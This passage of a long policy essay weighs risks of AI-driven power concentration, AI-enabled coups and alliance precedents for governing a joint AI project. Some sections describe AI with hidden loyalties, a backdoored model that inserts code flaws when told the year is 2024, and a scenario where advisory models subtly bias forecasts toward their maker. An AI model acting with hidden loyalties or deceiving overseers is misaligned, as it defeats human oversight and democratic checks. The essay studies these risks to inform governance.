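Davidson is most worried about copying. A follower can adopt an invention without repeating the work that led to it, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. A graph in OpenAI's announcement of o1 made it much easier for others to build similar models. Customers can train their own models on the answers of a leader's models, and rivals can take apart its robots. Spies and hackers would also help followers copy, although spies might have fewer people to recruit if AIs did most of the research.

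The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. Much of the world's industry is outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for example, helping a German factory build better robots, which would then be in Germany. Washington could ban such sales, but its own companies would lose revenue. Having several companies therefore helps limit the leader's power, because they compete for foreign customers, while a merged project could more easily refuse to sell.

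A coalition could avoid several of these limits because it could include most of the chip supply chain and start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries. So a coalition could be especially dangerous to everyone outside it, even if it protected its members from one another.

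The bloc's members might also worry that some of them would be outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together. But the United States may already produce close to half of the bloc's output, and AGI could push its share well past half.

### Could the others reverse it?

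A lead in technology might not last, because followers could catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by taking resources nobody owns, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Even if countries divided these resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 90 per cent of world output could keep 90 per cent of the solar system long after others had matched its technology.

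Other countries would probably try to stop the leader before it became too strong to check. Forethought suggests they could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until the leader shared its model weights. They could also resort to sabotage. If the leader were a private company, its own government could take it over.

A follower doesn't need the best AI to do serious damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A leader that wanted to disarm everyone else would have to protect its computers from many such models and also find a defence against nuclear weapons. Doing both is harder than building the best model, and no test of AI has come close to measuring that ability.

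### What each plan loses if the argument fails

The evidence suggests that the first to develop advanced AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but that this is not the most likely result. That could change if AI's contribution to research keeps rising.

If the argument fails, the security case for a single government becomes much less urgent, because rivals could match most of what a merger gained within a year. Sanders's argument for public ownership would be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on anyone having a lead.

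MacAskill's coalition would have less need for its monopoly on training. Its members might still want to share costs and agree on safety rules, but they could do both without combining their work in one project.

If nobody can get far ahead, the case for having several companies would mostly get stronger, since rivals could keep up with the leader. Davidson and Hadshar's plan to make a runaway leader sell its weights would also be less necessary. But a careful company couldn't protect the world by staying in front, and many projects would soon have whatever dangerous abilities the leader has.

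A government could use AI against its own citizens even if it were not ahead of China. It would only need to be stronger than the people and institutions that could stop it at home.

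## Would one government's own checks and balances survive?

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals alarmed the country, and within ten months Nixon had lost a Supreme Court case over his tape recordings and resigned.

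The security case for a single-government project relies on people like Richardson, courts, and legislatures to restrain the state. They might not be able to once the government has AI that can do their subordinates' work, or their own.

### Why a president needs other people

Constitutional checks work only if people act on them. A court can declare a government order illegal, but it has no soldiers to enforce its ruling. The marshals who enforce American federal court rulings belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but the programme stops only if the officials who make the payments obey.

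An illegal plan is harder to carry out the more people it needs. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If the plan needs only ten people, that chance is about 90 per cent.

Real people watch what others do, so their decisions aren't independent. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers in a coup mainly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. A small force may be enough if the rest of the army stays in its barracks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

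The same tendency protects mature democracies. American soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the Constitution, so a general who planned a coup would expect to fail. Of the more than 200 coups that succeeded between 1950 and 2010, very few were in mature democracies.

Elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on their power are a greater danger. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power and dismantled most of its checks over the next decade or two. But even leaders like Chávez need supporters to run the state, and must give them reasons to cooperate.

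### Three ways to do without them

*AI-Enabled Coups* is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Nobody has such robots yet, but if someone builds them, Davidson and colleagues expect three new dangers.

AI could be openly loyal to whoever holds an office, even if nobody plans a coup. The president is legally the commander-in-chief, so it would seem natural to train military AI to obey him. Its developers would probably also train it to obey the law, but they might not settle what it should do when his orders conflict with the law. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president might disagree about what the law is. An AI that knows only what its operators tell it could also be easier to deceive than an officer who reads the news.

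Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, but generals may not want machines to judge which orders are lawful. Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to program military robots simply to obey the president. A war would also leave less time for objections. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points out that states have historically used emergencies to expand their powers and bypass normal democratic checks.

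Loyal AI in the civil service could be dangerous even without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. Suppose 100,000 businesses break a minor rule and an agency has enough inspectors to pursue 1,000 of them. With AI inspectors, the agency could pursue them all, or the president could tell the agency to pursue only those whose owners donate to his opponents. Each prosecution might look sound to the judge who heard it. Human inspectors could notice the pattern and complain to a journalist.

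In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier also worry about automating officials' everyday judgement. But they warn of the opposite danger too, that private groups with AGI could become so powerful that the state can no longer govern. They think free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" between a despotic state and an absent one. Weakening the government to prevent tyranny could therefore go too far.

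AI could also have hidden loyalties, seeming to serve everyone while secretly helping one person. The head of an AI project could arrange this more easily than a president could, because project leaders control training. Today it would require many engineers, any of whom might expose the plan. If AI did the research instead, one generation of models with a hidden loyalty could pass it to the next, and eventually to the systems that the armed forces bought.

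Davidson doesn't think current models are clever enough for this. Researchers have trained a model to write secure code when told the year is 2023 and to add flaws when told it is 2024, but he expects thorough testing would probably reveal anything similar in a model today. Even much better AI might not be able to spread a hidden loyalty through an army, because armed forces use many kinds of equipment from different contractors and already look for foreign sabotage.

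The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI. If a project could run 100 million copies of a model as good as a top human expert, someone who secretly took 1 per cent of its computing power would have a million expert advisers. A president with that advantage could find legal loopholes and plan campaigns far faster than the opposition could respond. Secrecy would make such access easier to get, because the rules that keep spies away from a model would also exclude most people who might notice its misuse.

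Each danger makes the others worse. For example, a project leader whose AI researchers obey only him could have them build hidden loyalties into later models without needing to tell anyone else.

### What one central project would change

Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single national project unless other risks make it necessary, partly because no rival developer would be left to detect hidden loyalties in the project's AI. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal. Teams that could inspect the model's training data discovered the goal, but a team that could only question the model did not. A central project might refuse to show outsiders its data and audit itself instead, perhaps using AI with the same hidden loyalty.

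If there were several developers, an army could use one company's AI to monitor another's. With a single supplier, one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system the government used. Access to the best models would also become more exclusive, because the project would have no competitors pushing it to share them.

A merger would also make open loyalty easier to arrange. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the president might choose the head of a government project and could pick someone more compliant. Even so, separate companies offer limited protection, because if one refuses the president, he or she can ask another.

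Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed central project might reduce the risk of a coup, because so little constrains companies or the president today. He thinks several regulated projects would be safer still. *AI-Enabled Coups* says that any central project should answer to legislative committees and courts, and ideally to allied countries. If the government set up a project in a hurry because it feared China was about to overtake it, the project would be less likely to have all of this oversight.

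### How likely is a coup?

Davidson told AXRP's host that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10 per cent, and called the number "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives his estimate as about 10 per cent over the next 30 years. He thinks it quite likely that a few companies will build superintelligence and that their leaders will want somewhat more power. He is less sure that anyone would attempt something as extreme as a coup, or that it would work.

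He suggested giving each of these last two steps a chance of about 40 per cent, which makes 16 per cent for both. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company's leader and a president could each attempt a coup. If each attempt independently had a 16 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 29 per cent. Small changes in the assumptions can double or triple the answer, and no historical data can show which assumptions are right.

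*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't prove that people would lose control for good, and that one also has to explain why nobody could correct the problem. Davidson's explanation is that a ruler could replace the people who would otherwise correct it. After one coup in Ghana, he says, the new rulers eventually returned power to a more democratic government because so many groups were unhappy with them. With enough AI workers, the rulers might have been able to ignore this opposition.

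But this explanation depends on which jobs AI takes over first. If robots could replace soldiers but not nurses, electricians or dockers, a general strike could still make the country ungovernable. A would-be dictator with a loyal army could survive a strike for a while, though, so automating the army would be dangerous long before AI could do everything else.

### Losing power without a coup

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without anyone openly breaking the law. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, she imagines an American company, Apex AI, that automates AI research in 2029. The government fears China and puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the AI that advises the council.

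By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with its main competitor, but he drops the idea when the council's models predict that the economy would collapse. The models subtly favor Apex's interests, and no weaker model can detect this. The company's executives could seize power by 2035 but don't need to. Someone who only counted votes would miss what had happened, because three votes out of nine are not enough to control a council.

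Hadshar told Qureshi in an interview that elections could continue, but political parties might use biased AI to choose their candidates. In this scenario, most people would have no job and would vote for whoever promised the best state payments. A small group would make the important decisions about foreign policy and investment.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as the way people keep a government's goals in line with their own, since a government that ignores them loses office. Governments also have a financial reason to care about their citizens, because they need healthy, educated people who will work and pay tax. If nearly all revenue came from a few AI companies, a government would lose less by neglecting everyone else. Some governments that depend on oil revenue already have this problem.

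Hadshar takes seriously the objection that people should unite to prevent such an outcome because almost everyone would lose from it, including most people who are powerful now. But Hadshar also gives reasons why they might fail. Changes could happen faster than institutions can respond, a war or mass unemployment might distract people, and shareholders might be getting too rich to complain.

Her scenario is least convincing if many sources of advice compete. Journalists, judges and opposition parties with good models from different developers would be more likely to discover that Apex had biased the council's forecasts. Hadshar herself lists competition among developers as a reason power might stay more evenly distributed.

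But parts of this process don't need AGI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that support authoritarian practices in different kinds of states. Common features included merged databases, too much trust in automation and gaps in oversight. These features didn't divide neatly by type of government, and they didn't require especially accurate or advanced AI.

### The nuclear precedent

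The United States has already had to decide who should control a technology that seemed too dangerous and too fast for ordinary politics. After it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, President Harry Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express permission. The next year, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the nuclear programme from the army to five civilian commissioners. The Senate had to confirm them, and a joint committee of Congress supervised their work.

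This gave civilians control over the weapons but gave Congress no say in their use. The act allowed the president to order the commission to hand bombs to the armed forces, and Truman had it transfer nine in 1951, during the Korean War. A secret 1948 policy paper had already stated that the decision to use nuclear weapons in war belonged to the president.

Missiles made sharing this decision seem even less practical. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, which left a president only minutes to respond. The president still doesn't need the agreement of Congress, the defence secretary or any general to order a nuclear launch.

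Congress could still decide how many weapons to pay for and question the officials in charge of them. It could also try to require its consent before the United States used nuclear weapons first. Members have introduced bills to do this since 2016, but none has passed, and lawyers disagree about whether such a law would bind the commander-in-chief. Congress can remove a president, but not within half an hour. The courts can do even less. Judges have dismissed lawsuits in which members of Congress challenged a president's use of force, and a ruling made after a missile launch could not reverse it.

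Officers are allowed to refuse an illegal order, so in principle they are the last check. Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers could refuse, but when a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know. The Air Force has not encouraged its launch crews to think about such questions. In the 1970s Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

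The Soviet Union might not have feared an American counterattack if the crews ordered to carry it out were likely to stop and argue. Generals could one day make a similar case against military AI that questions its orders.

Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike was a more ordinary use of power. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and he gave the mills back. The table compares this seizure with a nuclear launch and with the misuse of AI officials.

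| | Seizing steel mills | Launching nuclear weapons | Using AI officials against opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must cooperate** | Many managers and workers | A few officers | Perhaps almost nobody |
| **Time for others to object** | Weeks | Minutes | Months or years, if they find out |
| **Can a court undo it?** | Yes | No | Only if the government still obeys courts |

US presidents have had sole authority over nuclear weapons for about 80 years, and none has used it to become a dictator. This is somewhat reassuring, but nuclear weapons are almost useless for arresting opponents or collecting taxes, so every president has still needed millions of people to do that kind of work. AI could do much of it, so giving one person control of AI would remove far more checks than giving presidents control of nuclear weapons did.

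The precedent is more worrying as an example of how a democracy gives up its checks. Congress passed the 1946 act and has left the president's authority in place ever since, so Truman didn't have to defy it. A future Congress could lawfully hand the president control of AI in the same way if speed seemed just as important there.

### Are domestic checks better than a treaty's?

Supporters of a national project can reply that a coalition would probably be worse. The United States has two centuries of practice in restraining its leaders. Federal judges can keep their jobs for life, and voters choose a new House of Representatives every two years. The 50 states run elections and have their own courts and police. A president can't dismiss a governor, although he can take command of a state's National Guard. A large press and a rival party have strong reasons to expose a president's abuses. When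 Hegseth punished Anthropic in 2026, a court in California ruled against him within six months.

A new treaty body would have few of these protections. Nobody would elect its board, and few people would protest to defend its charter. American officers swear to defend the Constitution, but they might feel no loyalty to a voting rule that diplomats agreed on a year earlier. The body might also give officials new excuses for secrecy. Intelligence agencies already withhold documents because an ally supplied the information, and a president could use the same argument to keep a joint project's records from Congress.

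The allies' votes may depend on American checks. If a president ignored a vote he had lost, the allies might need American judges to rule against him and American officers to obey the judges. A treaty would add little protection if he had already replaced or intimidated those judges and officers.

This is a good argument against relying on a charter alone, but it is weaker if the allies hold something the project needs. A president could replace American officials with loyal AI, but he couldn't replace the Dutch government, which could still block sales of chipmaking machines. This would not help much if he already had all the chips he needed. But allied checks don't depend on the president's subordinates, so they could survive when domestic checks had failed.

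American institutions have no automatic power over an AI project. A governor has no share of the model's weights, and a judge can't rule on a secret deployment that nobody has brought to court. Congress would have to give them access and authority before they could do much. Joining a coalition would not abolish American courts or elections, so the United States could keep its domestic checks and add those of its allies. The coalition would make things worse only if the harm from extra secrecy and confusion about who was responsible outweighed the benefit of the allies' influence.

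Domestic checks offer foreigners some indirect protection. Davidson thinks the United States is unlikely to dominate the rest of the world completely if power inside it remains divided, because some influential Americans are committed to democracy and trade and wouldn't want to dominate countries such as Britain. A dictator could ignore those Americans, so America's allies have reason to care about its courts and elections. But under a national project, the allies would have no veto of their own.

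### Could the allies' leaders collude?

MacAskill expects the members of a coalition to demand checks because each will fear the others. But their leaders may also fear losing power at home. They could agree that each government may use AI loyal to its own leader and that none will interfere in another's affairs, without ever planning a joint dictatorship. Davidson and colleagues mention in a footnote that states could make permanent non-interference treaties.

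Rulers have helped one another against their subjects before. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to act against revolutions in other states, and the next year Austrian troops restored the king of Naples to absolute power. These were monarchies, and elected leaders would find such a bargain harder to defend in public. But the bargain would still be more likely than the earlier calculation suggests, because that calculation assumed leaders decide independently, and each leader's willingness to accept the bargain would make it more attractive to the rest.

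Elections would make the bargain harder to keep secret. If each of the nine founding countries had a one in four chance of changing its leader in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all nine leaders would still be in office a year later would be about 7.5 per cent. A new leader could read the records and expose the bargain, but she might keep it instead, because the AI would now be loyal to her.

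Opposition parties and courts would have a stronger reason to object, because the AI would be loyal to someone else. MacAskill's plan gives board seats to countries, and their governments would presumably fill them. The people with the most to lose from the bargain might therefore have no representative on the board.

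## Have alliances bound their strongest member?

Forethought's plan for a coalition is meant to make it harder for the leading country to "slide into a dictatorship". It can do this only if the United States respects its allies' votes and vetoes even when they go against its interests. No alliance has faced this test with AI, but several have tried to restrain a much stronger member on other matters, with mixed results.

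### Intelsat

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's plan, began in 1964 with temporary rules. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to own a worldwide satellite network together, with votes in proportion to their expected use of it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, but the treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0. The treaty's figure fits the other rules better. Later members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, reducing everyone else's share proportionally. That would cut an American share of 61 per cent to 50.6, still a majority, but would cut a share of 60.1 to just below half.

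This majority could settle ordinary questions, but decisions on fourteen subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in all. The European members held 30.5 votes and could block such a decision by voting together. But if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States, it needed only four more votes, which any one of Britain, France or West Germany could supply.

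The Europeans also couldn't block decisions that would shape the early network for long. If sixty days passed without a decision on the type of satellite, a budget item, a contract or a launch, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on bringing these three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

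COMSAT, a private company set up under an act of Congress, held the American votes. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT also managed the network, so it had 61 per cent of the votes on the committee that supervised its work, although it needed other members' votes to set its own pay.

The committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This could be because the United States proposed only what its allies would accept, or because the allies saw little point in opposing a member that could usually win after sixty days.

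The renegotiation is better evidence. The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to negotiate permanent ones later, which everyone expected to suit it less well. It had to convene a conference in early 1969, but it could have refused the result and kept its majority. The temporary rules would remain in force until replaced, and any replacement needed the approval of members with two thirds of the votes.

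Instead, the United States gave up its voting majority in INTELSAT. The permanent agreement, reprinted in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), came into force in February 1973, three years later than planned. No governor on the new board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much their country used the network, and COMSAT's management contract would end after six years. Important decisions now needed either two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule the United States, so it needed three others on its side to block a decision.

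The United States had good reasons to keep its promise. By 1969 the network covered the world, and the Americans had made the early choices they cared about most. Forethought's study describes this as trading long-term influence for speed and early control, at a time when all sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The United States also needed partners for as long as the network ran, because a satellite call between two countries needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments had to build or permit the stations abroad.

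The United States was less generous with its rockets. No other Western country could launch communications satellites, and in 1965 a presidential memorandum banned American launches of those outside Intelsat. The United States did launch the Franco-German satellite Symphonie in 1974, but only on condition that its owners not use it commercially. By then Europe was developing its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

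The permanent agreement let members set up separate satellite systems after consulting Intelsat, which could respond only with recommendations. This weakened the ban on rival systems that the United States had wanted to keep. But in 1984 President Reagan used the looser rule to let American companies compete with Intelsat. The United States had accepted that its partners could outvote it, but they could not stop it from doing business outside Intelsat.

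### The British veto on the atomic bomb

Britain had a much stronger right on paper. The US State Department's *Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom* records that the two countries agreed at Quebec on 19 August 1943 to pool their atomic research. They also promised not to use the bomb against anyone else "without each other's consent", according to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*. This gave Britain a complete veto, although the Americans were paying for most of the work.

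The United States did ask for Britain's consent. On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee overseeing the collaboration that Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Churchill later wrote that nobody had spent a moment discussing whether to use it. The United States followed the consent rule, but because Britain shared its aim, the Americans had to give up almost nothing to do so.

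After the war, the United States did not keep its promises to cooperate with Britain on atomic energy. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. When Roosevelt died, American officials couldn't find their copy of the agreement, which someone had misfiled. Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945, but then refused to help Britain build its own atomic plants. In August 1946, he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made it illegal to share most atomic information with any foreign country. Nearly everyone in Congress was unaware of the Quebec Agreement when they voted on the act.

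A few senior senators learned of the British veto in 1947 and were appalled that another country could forbid the United States to use its most powerful weapon. Britain was in a weak position because it needed American money, and Congress would soon vote on the Marshall Plan for aid to Europe. But Britain had uranium to trade, because the two countries divided the Belgian Congo's output equally and Britain had more than it could yet use. In January 1948, less than four and a half years after gaining the veto, Britain gave it up and let the United States take the Congo's entire output for two years, in return for limited technical information.

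A public treaty approved by the Senate might have lasted longer than a secret agreement between two leaders. Congress could still have overridden the treaty, but its members would have known they were doing so. The larger problem was that Britain had already made its main contribution. Its scientists had moved to America and helped build the bomb, and Britain couldn't take back their work.

Later promises were weaker. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that the United States was considering using the atomic bomb in Korea, and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington. Truman privately promised him that he would consult Britain first. His advisers kept this promise out of the public statement, which expressed only a desire to keep Attlee informed.

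The United States eventually reached secret understandings with Britain, Canada and West Germany about consultation. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that American officials wanted loose terms to avoid limits on their "freedom of action", and secrecy so that other European NATO members wouldn't ask for the same. The British arrangement came to cover nuclear depth charges stored in Britain for a Dutch unit, but the Dutch were not supposed to know about the arrangement.

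The United States resumed close atomic cooperation with Britain in 1958, when it again had something to gain from sharing. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had frightened American leaders by launching the first satellite.

### What a second key added

At about the same time, the United States was placing missiles in Europe that needed two countries to fire them. It stationed sixty Thor missiles in Britain with British crews. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. A prime minister who opposed an attack could order the British officer not to turn the key.

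The British key was a great improvement on a promise to consult. Nothing would happen until a British officer turned it, so Britain didn't have to discover a breach and then persuade Washington to correct it. An act of Congress couldn't have replaced the officer's action either.

But the key controlled only the missiles in Britain. The United States had more than 20,000 other warheads in the early 1960s, and could have started a nuclear war from its own territory without asking anyone. The key gave Britain a say over launches from British sites, but not over American nuclear policy as a whole. Even that limited say mattered, because the Soviet Union would probably have struck back at those sites. Italy wanted similar power and, according to the National Security Archive, asked for "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its soil.

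American officials were more worried that an ally might act without them. The United States had assured the Soviet Union that it kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons it stored for NATO forces, according to another document from the National Security Archive. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe found American bombs already loaded on allied aircraft, in one case with only one American sentry. President Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements "actually conformed to law". He stopped further deliveries to allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links.

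One memorandum from the National Security Archive raised the question of whether to lock all the nuclear weapons or only the most dangerous, such as the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and whether to include the weapons of American units in Europe or only those assigned to allied forces. The President and the Bomb's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) describes the crash programme for the locks that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out in June 1962. Because Americans would hold the codes, the locks gave the United States, the strongest member, more control over its allies without giving them any new control over it.

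Turkey's second key could have prevented a launch of the Jupiter missiles based there, but it couldn't keep the missiles in the country. To help end the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove them, without asking the Turkish government. Similarly, an ally with a shared key to an AI model could stop that model from running, but it couldn't oblige the United States to keep using the model rather than train another at home.

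The locks did offer some protection against instability in an allied country. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut off power to Incirlik air base, where outside experts believe the United States kept about fifty nuclear bombs. They later arrested the base's Turkish commander. If rebels had captured the bombs, they would still have needed the codes to set them off as designed.

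The United States also proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO members would own and crew together, but it wanted to keep a veto over firing the missiles. France refused to take part, Britain was reluctant, and President Johnson let the proposal lapse. The allies would have paid for a share in a force they couldn't use without American permission, and the United States could still have used the rest of its weapons without consulting them.

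### When a member becomes less democratic

None of these arrangements dealt with a member whose democracy was failing. NATO has no procedure for expelling or suspending such a member. The army officers who seized power in Greece in 1967 used an emergency plan made for a communist uprising in wartime. Greece remained in NATO throughout the seven-year dictatorship because its allies valued its bases and its position near the Soviet Union.

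The European Union (EU) has stronger rules. Under Article 7 of its founding treaty, four fifths of the governments can declare that a member is at clear risk of seriously breaching the EU's values. Suspending its vote is harder, because all the other governments must first agree that the breach is serious and persistent. The European Parliament began this procedure against Hungary in 2018, after Viktor Orbán had spent eight years weakening the country's courts and media. The other governments held hearings but never suspended Hungary's vote.

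Poland's government faced the same procedure, and it and Hungary's government had promised to protect each other. Under a unanimity rule, one friendly government can block a decision. If each of 26 other governments independently had only a 5 per cent chance of refusing, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that all would agree. The friendship between Orbán and Poland's leaders made that chance much lower.

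Withholding money was easier because it required only 15 of the 27 countries, with 65 per cent of the EU's population, instead of unanimity. In 2022 the EU suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary because of weak controls on corruption and public contracts, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. It also held back other money. A year later the European Commission found that Hungary had made enough reforms to justify releasing about $12.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026). The Commission announced this the day before a summit at which Orbán could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. It denied any connection, but Orbán's other vetoes clearly gave him bargaining power.

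Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán on 12 April 2026, after 16 years in power (Pala, 2026, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*). His successor, Péter Magyar, had campaigned on recovering the frozen money. Magyar's government strengthened the anti-corruption authority and applied to join the EU's public prosecutor's office. In May the Commission agreed to release €16.4 billion if Hungary met a long list of conditions. In October the EU lifted the curbs on €4.2 billion (Euronews, 2026, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*). Antena 3 had reported in September that another €2 billion was still blocked over asylum, child protection and academic freedom.

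The frozen money probably helped Magyar by giving voters a practical reason to care about courts and corruption. It is hard to say how much, since Hungary's economy had been stagnant for years and voters had other complaints. The pressure worked through an election that Orbán could still lose. A ruler whose AI could spy on opponents or rig an election might be able to ignore such pressure.

Hungary was also an easy member to punish. It has about 2 per cent of the EU's population and receives more from the budget than it pays in. The EU was gentler with two of its largest economies in 2003, when France and Germany broke its limit on budget deficits. Germany itself had demanded strict rules in the 1990s. The Commission recommended the next step towards penalties, but too few finance ministers supported it, and the ministers put the procedure on hold. The European Court of Justice later ruled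 that the way they did this was unlawful. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules, and neither country paid a fine.

### Which rules held?

The table leaves out Hungary because it was never the EU's strongest member.

| Rule | What it asked of the strong | Did they keep to it? | What supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelsat's permanent terms** | To give up a majority | Yes | Mutual need and a treaty |
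| **British consent, 1945** | To ask an ally that agreed | Yes | A shared war aim |
| **British veto after the war** | To let an ally forbid use of the bomb | No, it ended in 1948 | A secret promise |
| **British key to Thor missiles** | To launch only with a British officer | Yes, but nobody tested it | Physical control |
| **EU deficit limit, 2003** | To cut French and German deficits | No | Law and a court |

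These are only a few cases, but no rule in the table bound a strong member against its wishes through law alone. Law did help in Intelsat's case, by setting a date for the negotiations and making clear to everyone what to expect.

World trade provides a more encouraging example. In 2003 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against American tariffs on steel, and the EU prepared to put its own tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within weeks. The ruling made the EU's threat legitimate, and the threat gave the United States a reason to comply. But the United States later blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear a new appeal. The strongest member can therefore escape rulings without leaving the organisation if it can block the appointment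 of judges.

An AI coalition could have the same weakness. If MacAskill's expert committee needed American votes to fill its vacancies, the United States could, by blocking appointments, delay the finding that AGI had arrived and the talks on permanent rules that would follow. A safer rule would let the existing experts stay until others replaced them.

### How far do satellites and bombs resemble AI?

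Like a joint AI project, Intelsat developed a commercial technology with strategic uses and hired companies to do much of the work, but there was much less to gain by taking it over. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at around $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could make the second figure far larger. A country that held 52 per cent of the shares and took the other 48 per cent would gain about $11 billion from the satellite market and $288 billion from the AI market. Larger benefits increase the temptation to break an agreement, though Forethought argues that they also make one easier to reach, because even a small share is valuable.

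In the 1960s the United States expected its lead to shrink, so it lost little by promising its allies more power later. If it expected AI to increase its lead, it would have a reason to postpone permanent terms. MacAskill's draft would probably allow this, because it has no fallback if the talks fail. A stricter treaty could cut the American share to, say, 40 per cent if the deadline passed without an agreement. The other members would have to write that rule while the United States still needed them.

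America's need for its allies might also be less lasting with AI than it was with satellites. The United States had the technology to build a satellite network by itself, but it always needed foreign ground stations. For AI, it now needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, but Forethought notes that this dependence might end if the United States developed its own industry or already owned enough chips to build AGI. The allies would then be in much the same position as Britain in 1946. They might lose their influence more slowly than Britain did, since AI companies keep replacing old chips with better ones, but a project could do a great deal with the chips it already had.

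AI resembles the bomb more closely in its military importance. That makes it harder to share, and Congress might react to an allied veto over the most powerful American AI much as the senators did in 1947. But companies also sell AI for everyday uses, so allies could threaten to close their markets to it. Britain could not make that threat over the bomb, which had no commercial market.

A key also works better for a missile than for an AI model. A copy of a missile's launch instructions is useless without the missile, but a thief who copied a model's weights could run them elsewhere. A key on the original data centre would not stop the thief unless it also prevented copying.

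Allies would also find it harder to tell when someone had ignored their veto. Britain would have noticed if the United States had dropped an atomic bomb without its consent, and Intelsat's members could see who launched a satellite. But a government could run an AI model inside an intelligence agency for months before its allies knew there was anything to object to.

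## Laws and overseers that can limit deployment

Judges and members of Congress, like allies, can't object to a use of AI that they don't know about. A project that answers to one state therefore needs overseers whom it must notify before each sensitive use and who can refuse it. Under a separation of powers, one body would train the models, another would decide what anyone may use them for, and auditors independent of both would check what the models had done. Courts and the legislature would settle disputes.

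### One request for surveillance

Suppose the United States has merged its AI companies into one project, and a security agency wants a model to search the phone locations, bank payments and street-camera footage of everyone in the country. The agency says it is looking for terrorists. Its request could fail at five points:

1. Congress refuses to pay for it, or passes a law against it.
2. The laboratory refuses to adapt a model for the purpose, or has already trained its models to turn down such work.
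3. A deployment board rejects the request, or approves it with conditions, such as a warrant for each person and an end date.
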